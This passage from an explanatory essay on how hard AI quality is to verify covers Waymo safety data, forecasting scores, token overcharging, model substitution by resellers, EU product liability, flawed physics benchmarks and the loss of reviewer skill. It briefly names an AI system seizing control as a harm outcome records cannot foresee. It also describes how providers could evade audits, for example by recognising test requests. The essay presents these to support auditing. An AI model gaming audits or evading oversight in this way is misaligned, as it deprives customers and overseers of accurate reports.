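The human column is an estimate. The police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raised the figure for injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record is weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar country road.

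Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders have checked part of it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Their study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, then compared the remaining crashes with those human drivers had reported to police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes. In Austin, where the sample was smallest, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

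Nobody could calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Without the mileage, ten crashes could be a good record over 50 million miles or a terrible one over 50,000.

On June 24, Waymo (2026) released its figures for the period to the end of March. That delay is short compared with the Swedish trial, which published its main result almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

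### Forecasts that come due

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong if it fails to happen, so nobody can judge a single forecast by its outcome. Forecasting contests, some of which accept AI systems as well as people, solve this by judging forecasters on many questions, each with a date on which everyone will know the answer.

A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe, so this method, unlike a human rater, doesn't reward an answer for sounding confident.

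Telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions. Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 70%, and one entrant always says 70% while the other says 60%. The worse forecaster will still be ahead more than one time in five after 50 questions, and about one time in twenty after 200. Real contests need more questions, because several answers may depend on the same election or war.

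A forecasting contest can't score a forecast until its question resolves. This delay is very useful for testing AI because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts, so they can't have leaked into its training, as the answers to an old benchmark can. But contests can only use questions that will have a clear answer soon, and a good score on whether a bill will pass by March is weaker evidence about a model's forecasts for 2050 than about its other short-term forecasts.

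### Rare harms and new versions

Pooling outcome records works poorly for rare harms. If a harm happens once in *N* cases under the existing method, a new method needs about 3*N* cases without that harm before anyone can be 95% confident that it is better. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about one crash with serious injuries per 4.8 million miles, so showing that self-driving cars have fewer would take about 14 million miles without one. Slightly more than one American dies in traffic per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths would take well over 200 million miles without a death. Outcome records cannot give advance warning of a harm that could happen only once, such as an AI system seizing control.

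New versions cause a different problem, because a record describes only the system that produced it. Waymo says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose a software update doubled the rates of both injury crashes and serious crashes. Over four weeks, there would be about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, which the company would probably notice. Over a whole year, there would be about 5 serious crashes instead of 2, a difference that could easily be chance. At the end of that year, the combined record from before and after the update would still show about 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

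The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026). A hospital that buys a later version has to assume it is at least as good. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

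Leading developers release new language models every few months, so a five-year trial of a chatbot's medical advice would test a model that hardly anybody still used. A developer could run shorter trials, but somebody would also have to record the outcomes. Doctors record cancers and companies must report crashes, whereas usually nobody records what happened to a person who followed a chatbot's advice about a lease.

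### Paying for hidden text

Customers of AI services also have trouble checking the bill. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. They often bill for a model's written reasoning but show only a summary, partly to stop competitors from copying the full text. The customer therefore cannot count the tokens billed. Billing for tokens the model never produced would be what economists call overcharging.

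A provider that charges by the token can overcharge even when the customer sees all the text. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", a dishonest provider can report four.

Customers could ask for the probability that the model gave each token, because an odd division of the text into tokens would then look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the plausible-looking division with the most tokens is computationally hard. But a dishonest provider only needs one with more tokens than the true division, and their simple method found such divisions with little computation. It added up to 11.2% to the bill for a small Llama model when the plausibility test was loose and 0.28% when it was strict.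 They showed that a provider could overcharge this way but didn't accuse any provider of having done so.

Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport tokens. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20% and reports 25% more tokens earns the same from each answer as an honest rival. Customers who compare posted prices will choose the dishonest provider.

Artola Velasco and colleagues show that charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport how the text divides into tokens. If tokens cost $10 per million and average four characters each, the provider can charge $2.50 per million characters and keep the same average margin. But customers can't count the characters in reasoning they never see. Charging by the character also doesn't remove the incentive for overtreatment, because a provider still earns more when its model writes more than the task needs.

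Researchers have proposed several audits for hidden reasoning. In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider and evaded all three audits they tested. One of these, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), is a statistical test for misreporting across many outputs. Hoque and colleagues got about 51% of extra tokens past it, even though it assumes that the auditor can read the full reasoning. Against the weakest audit, they could raise an honest $100 bill for reasoning to about $1,569. These results also come from experiments, not real bills.

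All three audits rely on evidence that the provider supplies or can influence. It helps if the auditor picks the exact test only after the provider has submitted its evidence. In one experiment, this cut the share of invented reasoning that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues think that a reliable audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control, and discuss three sources:

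- secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs the result;
- a cryptographic proof that the model did the computation;
- a third party that runs the request again.

An accurate counter is enough only for visible text. With hidden reasoning, a provider could feed the counter invented text, so the hardware also has to confirm that the model produced the text. Hoque and colleagues did not build any of these systems, and the cost of running them for millions of customers is still an open question.

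### Which model answered?

A provider can also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from the market of unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers.

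Researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing their answers to a fixed set of questions with a library of answers from known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model better than the advertised one. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly failed 3% of honest services. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm. A better match with a different model doesn't prove that the reseller substituted it, and the result doesn't apply to the developers' own services.

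One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The two models score 45% and 43% on difficult science questions, so a customer who asked about science would hardly notice the swap. On competition mathematics they score 14% and 3%. A model could also match its advertised name and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there and 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

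Other researchers have compared ways to detect when a provider swaps one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on compressed versions of a model, which cost less to run and write almost the same text. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that swap the model for only some answers.

| Check | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
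| Asking the model what it is | Careless swaps | The provider can tell the model what to say |
| A program that recognises writing style | A different model, about 98% of the time | No better than a coin toss for compressed versions |
| Comparing the probabilities of each token | Smaller differences than text alone reveals | Many providers don't disclose them |
| Counting out-of-place answers (*API-TAIL*) | Most swaps of one request in ten | Needs a copy of the advertised model |
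| Secure hardware | Any swap, in principle | The provider has to install it |

*API-TAIL* calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It corrects for settings that affect every answer, because honest providers choose these differently, and then counts the answers that still stand out. When a provider used a substitute model for 10% of answers, audits of 200 requests, each costing less than 16 cents in fees, caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. In one comparison, the audits never caught the substitute, which was an earlier release of the advertised model. They wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 7% of the time.

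The method requires a copy of the model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes another low-cost test, which compares a reseller's answers with a reference fingerprint for each model. Like the DNA test for fish, these checks let buyers verify a credence attribute with a small sample, until the provider learns to recognise the test requests and uses the advertised model for those.

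### The EU's new liability rules

In the laboratory markets, liability improved customers' chances of getting the right treatment far more than verifiability or reputation did. The European Union is about to extend a form of liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Products marketed earlier stay under rules from 1985.

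Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. The deadline matters to victims because a person normally can't rely on a directive against a private company. If a state is late, victims there have to wait for the new national law or hope that judges interpret the old one in their favor.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's servers. It exempts free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update.

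Proving a defect in an AI system would be hopeless for most people without access to the company's records, so the directive helps in two ways. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must also presume a defect in certain cases, unless the company proves otherwise:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
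- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to business property. The owner of the online shop therefore couldn't use it to recover the sales she lost because of a hidden weakness in her program. Her customers couldn't claim under it just because somebody had read their addresses, though data protection law might help them.

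A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault caused harm through an AI system, including harm outside product liability, such as discrimination in hiring. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on each country's rules.

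### Harm that nobody can prove

Liability works only if somebody notices the failure, traces it to the provider, proves it and collects damages. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models firms that use AI for professional work and promise to pay for its mistakes. The promise gives a firm a reason to keep people who can catch the errors, but only to the extent that clients can prove those errors.

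Suppose two firms use an AI that makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs. The careful firm catches 90% of these mistakes and the careless firm catches 40%. Both promise to pay clients $1,000 for every mistake a client can prove.

| Mistakes that clients can prove | Careful firm pays per job | Careless firm pays per job | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $30.00 | $25.00 |
| 2% | $0.20 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

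If skilled checkers cost $10 per job, hiring them is profitable in the first row but not in the second. Promising $10,000 would be just enough to offset the lower chance of proof, and the firm would need enough money to honour the promise, which insurance can supply. But in Bauer's model, an insurer that never inspects firms charges careful and careless ones the same premium for the part it covers, so the insurance doesn't help clients tell them apart. Bauer also notes that some general liability policies began to exclude harm from generative AI in January 2026.

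Outcome records can prove that a system did harm without identifying anyone it harmed. Suppose a flawed update to a screening program raised the number of interval cancers in a large group of women from 90 to 120. The records would show that the update probably harmed about 30 women, but each of the 120 would have only a 25% chance of being one of them. If a court required each woman to show that the flaw more likely than not caused her cancer to go undetected, it would reject every claim. The directive's presumptions may not change this, because a victim in a complex case must still show that the link is likely. A regulator could act on the total without identifying a victim, as Gujarat's regulator did with smoke readings.

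Lawsuits are even less likely to reveal overtreatment. The woman whose screening led to surgery for a harmless cancer believes it saved her life, so she has no reason to ask a court for the evidence.

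## Surveys and repeated measurements: how the classes shift as AI improves

An attribute's class depends on how hard it is for the evaluator to check, and progress in AI makes checking harder in some cases and easier in others. When a model's work goes beyond what its evaluator could do, checking gets harder, and a search attribute may become an experience or credence attribute. Better tools and AI assistance make checking easier, so some attributes move back.

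Attributes can also change class because there is more to check. Suppose a research group has 40 hours a week for checking analyses, and a proper check takes two hours. The group can then check 20 analyses a week. If it produces 10, it can check them all. If AI lets it produce 100, it has to take 80 on trust, even though no single analysis has become harder to judge.

### Wrong answers in the key

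Tests written by experts give some of the best evidence that AI is overtaking its evaluators. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because the experts who had contributed the problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. The researchers found these errors when they consulted the experts. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case.

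The experts' solutions were no longer a reliable check on the model. But the model's answers gave the experts a second opinion that helped them see where to look for mistakes they had missed.

A larger audit found many more faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 faults they classified, 194 were in the question or the reference answer, 95 were in the grading, and only 19 were in the model's answer. (The 19 understates how often models err, because for four benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.)

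Experts had written three of the benchmarks from scratch:

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference answer | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47% | 79% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | 61% | 87% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32% | 88% |

Many of the faults do not show that the model knew more physics than the author. One CritPt question required an energy but did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. In another benchmark, the automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6*P*/18. Only a wrong reference solution suggests that the model did better than the expert, and the total of 194 also includes unclear questions.

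Some of the model's remaining errors were also easy to check. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly worked out as 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, it then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A reader who couldn't have derived the three numbers could still notice that the model hadn't added them as the question asked.

### Errors that nobody disputes

An audit that starts from answers marked wrong can find errors only where the model and the answer key disagree. If both make the same mistake, the model gets the point and no one reviews the answer.

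The physicists did not review the other 104 questions in HLE-Physics. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and its corrected score to about 91 out of 116. The score rose mainly because the physicists removed 86 faulty questions that the model had failed. Any faulty questions it had passed stayed in, so the corrected score may be too high.

The samples from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt give a better idea of how common faults are, because the physicists reviewed every question in them, whatever the model had answered. They found faults in 60% of the CMT-Benchmark questions and 38% of the CritPt questions.

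Someone also has to be able to settle the dispute. Ansari and colleagues left out 14 CritPt questions because they could not find enough experts in the right subfields. They also had no access to CritPt's official answers, so their physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% against these answers on the remaining 56 questions, before anyone had repaired the wording. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32% for all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation. A reader who can't do the physics has to decide which group of experts to trust.

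*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older benchmarks, including the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, reappeared unchanged in newer ones after people had come to treat the old answers as settled. If a developer then uses such answers to train a model, training rewards the model for giving the wrong answer instead of the correct one.

### Using AI to find mistakes

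The Swedish screening trial provides the strongest evidence that AI can help human reviewers, although AI-supported screening still missed nearly one cancer in five.

Several studies have used models or statistics to find faulty test questions for people to review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the answer keys of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions with the answers of several models. A person checked the original exam wherever at most one model agreed with the key, and found two wrong answers in a high-school exam. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to guide an expert, who found 16 invalid questions that earlier reviewers had missed.

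Such methods can save experts a lot of reading. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent checked 1,047 answers to medical calculations. At least four copies flagged 279 of the answers as suspicious, so a doctor who reviewed only those would skip nearly three quarters of the benchmark. Physicians reviewed seven answers and agreed with the agent on all of them.

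All seven reviews confirmed the agent's warnings, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If a third of the warnings were false, seven reviews of randomly chosen warnings would still find no false ones about 6% of the time. The reviews also don't show how many errors the agent missed, and its five copies probably missed many of the same ones.

Automatic warning signs can miss most errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several of them on 373 questions, including nine that experts had already found to be flawed. The signs flagged between two and four of the nine. This was still much better than picking questions at random, which would have required about 41 reviews for each flaw found. Warning signs therefore help an expert decide what to read first, but a question without a warning may still be flawed.

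### The race between making and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI makes work cheaper to produce much faster than it makes work cheaper to verify. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge push down the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Tasks then fall into four groups:

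| | People can afford to verify the work | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone contains work that AI can produce almost for free but whose quality is a credence attribute. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow. Businesses first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds, but they are now giving it longer tasks. Competition encourages companies to skip the checks, because a company that does so keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm.

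A simple calculation shows what the argument does and doesn't imply. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 to produce and $50 to check, and the cost of producing it halves every year:

| Year | Cost of production | Checking, if its cost never falls | Checking, if its cost falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 (33% of the total) | $50 (33%) |
| 3 | $12.50 | $50 (80%) | $25.60 (67%) |
| 5 | $3.13 | $50 (94%) | $16.38 (84%) |

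Checking takes up a growing share of the total cost in both cases, so people will increasingly see it as the bottleneck. But checked work also becomes much cheaper, falling from $150 to $53 apiece in one case and to about $20 in the other. The danger is that people will be tempted to skip the check, since doing so saves only a third of the cost at first but nearly all of it later.

One objection is that AI can also make checking easier. Catalini and colleagues accept that verification can grow along with AI's abilities if people invest in it, but they warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Celik (2026) similarly argues in *The Socratic PAUSE* that agreement among models is not independent verification.

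This warning applies to model reviewers, but not to every automatic check. A proof checker does not share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. Checking a proof has therefore become easier along with producing one, except for the work of reading the statement. The argument is strongest for work that has no exact specification or must be tested in the physical world.

### What scientists report

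Science is a good test of the argument because scientists already spend much of their time checking ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

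This partly supports Catalini and colleagues, but the obstacle is often laboratory testing rather than limited human attention. A biologist who wants to know whether a predicted protein works has to make and test it in a living system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be very expensive and mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

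A longer list of untested ideas can also help. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year does better with 200 ideas than with 30 if it can tell which are promising. If it can't, the extra 170 are of little use.

The survey gives less support to the idea that checking uses up most of the time AI saves. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists with a net saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, but only 46% spent more than a quarter, which would be an hour and three quarters of a seven-hour saving.

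These figures are impressions, and people often misjudge how long their work would have taken without a tool. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey also can't show whether the checking worked, because a scientist who checks an output for ten minutes and misses the error reports the same time as one who finds it.

Records of use avoid some of these problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise, so they seem to direct their attention partly to the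 harder work. But the records don't show what the scientists checked outside the chat, so they may have checked some of the other outputs too.

The pressure on reviewers is easier to see in the number of papers. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The limit makes the most prolific authors, who know their papers better than a moderator does, choose which ones to submit, though it doesn't make any paper easier to judge.

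### Fewer errors, fewer checks

As models improve, checking their work also becomes less rewarding. Suppose an error costs a user $1,000, and a $50 check always catches it. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves $200 on average, so it is worth the $50. Once the error rate falls to 2%, a check saves only $20 on average, and the user stops checking.

Correctness is then no longer a search attribute for this user, but she is better off. She used to spend $50 checking each output, and now loses $20 on average to errors. So a user isn't always worse off when an attribute becomes harder to judge or is no longer worth judging.

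She has to know the error rate is 2%, but she has stopped collecting the evidence. Continuing to check one output in ten, chosen at random, would cost her $5 per output and would eventually show whether the rate had changed.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans. Weighted by distance, the average span she crosses is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every span equally would make the bridge look safer than it is for her.

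Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but a person crossing it still spends 80% of the walk on the longer spans and can't see where they are. Similarly, a better model may fail less often without making its failures easier to predict. Users can learn from experience which tasks it handles well, but Gans shows that this can be slow when there are many kinds of task. A tool that warned them where the model was likely to fail would help even if the model didn't improve.

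### Losing the skill to check

All of these checks depend on people who can recognise mistakes, a skill they usually learned by doing the work themselves. Catalini and colleagues expect such people to become scarcer, because companies give AI the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them.

There are early signs of the first. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young physicists. They now think such problems should be assigned only if everyone understands that the purpose is practice. But the experts could correct the answer key because they knew how to do such calculations themselves.

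Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, according to research cited by Catalini and colleagues. This could mean fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, but the figure doesn't measure anyone's ability to review. Catalini and colleagues expect practice with AI simulations to help people reach mastery sooner, which could offset some of the loss.

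Bauer cites more direct evidence from medicine. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after using AI routinely. Bauer distinguishes this from a 2025 finding by Bastani and colleagues that unrestricted AI help impairs beginners' learning. Experienced reviewers can recover a skill by practising it again, but beginners may never have acquired it.

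The loss of skill matters most for what the AI misses. If an AI system finds 90 of 100 growths, a doctor who finds half of the remaining 10 raises the total to 95. If her skill declines and she finds only one of them, the total falls to 91. If she used to find 80 by herself, the clinic would still be doing better than it did without AI, so its overall results might not reveal the decline.

A clinic could measure that skill by having doctors read some cases without AI, which would also keep them in practice. But this takes time, and a competitor might skip it. Bauer suggests that insurers could make it worthwhile by inspecting training records, drills and staffing, and charging less to firms that still have people who can catch the AI's errors.
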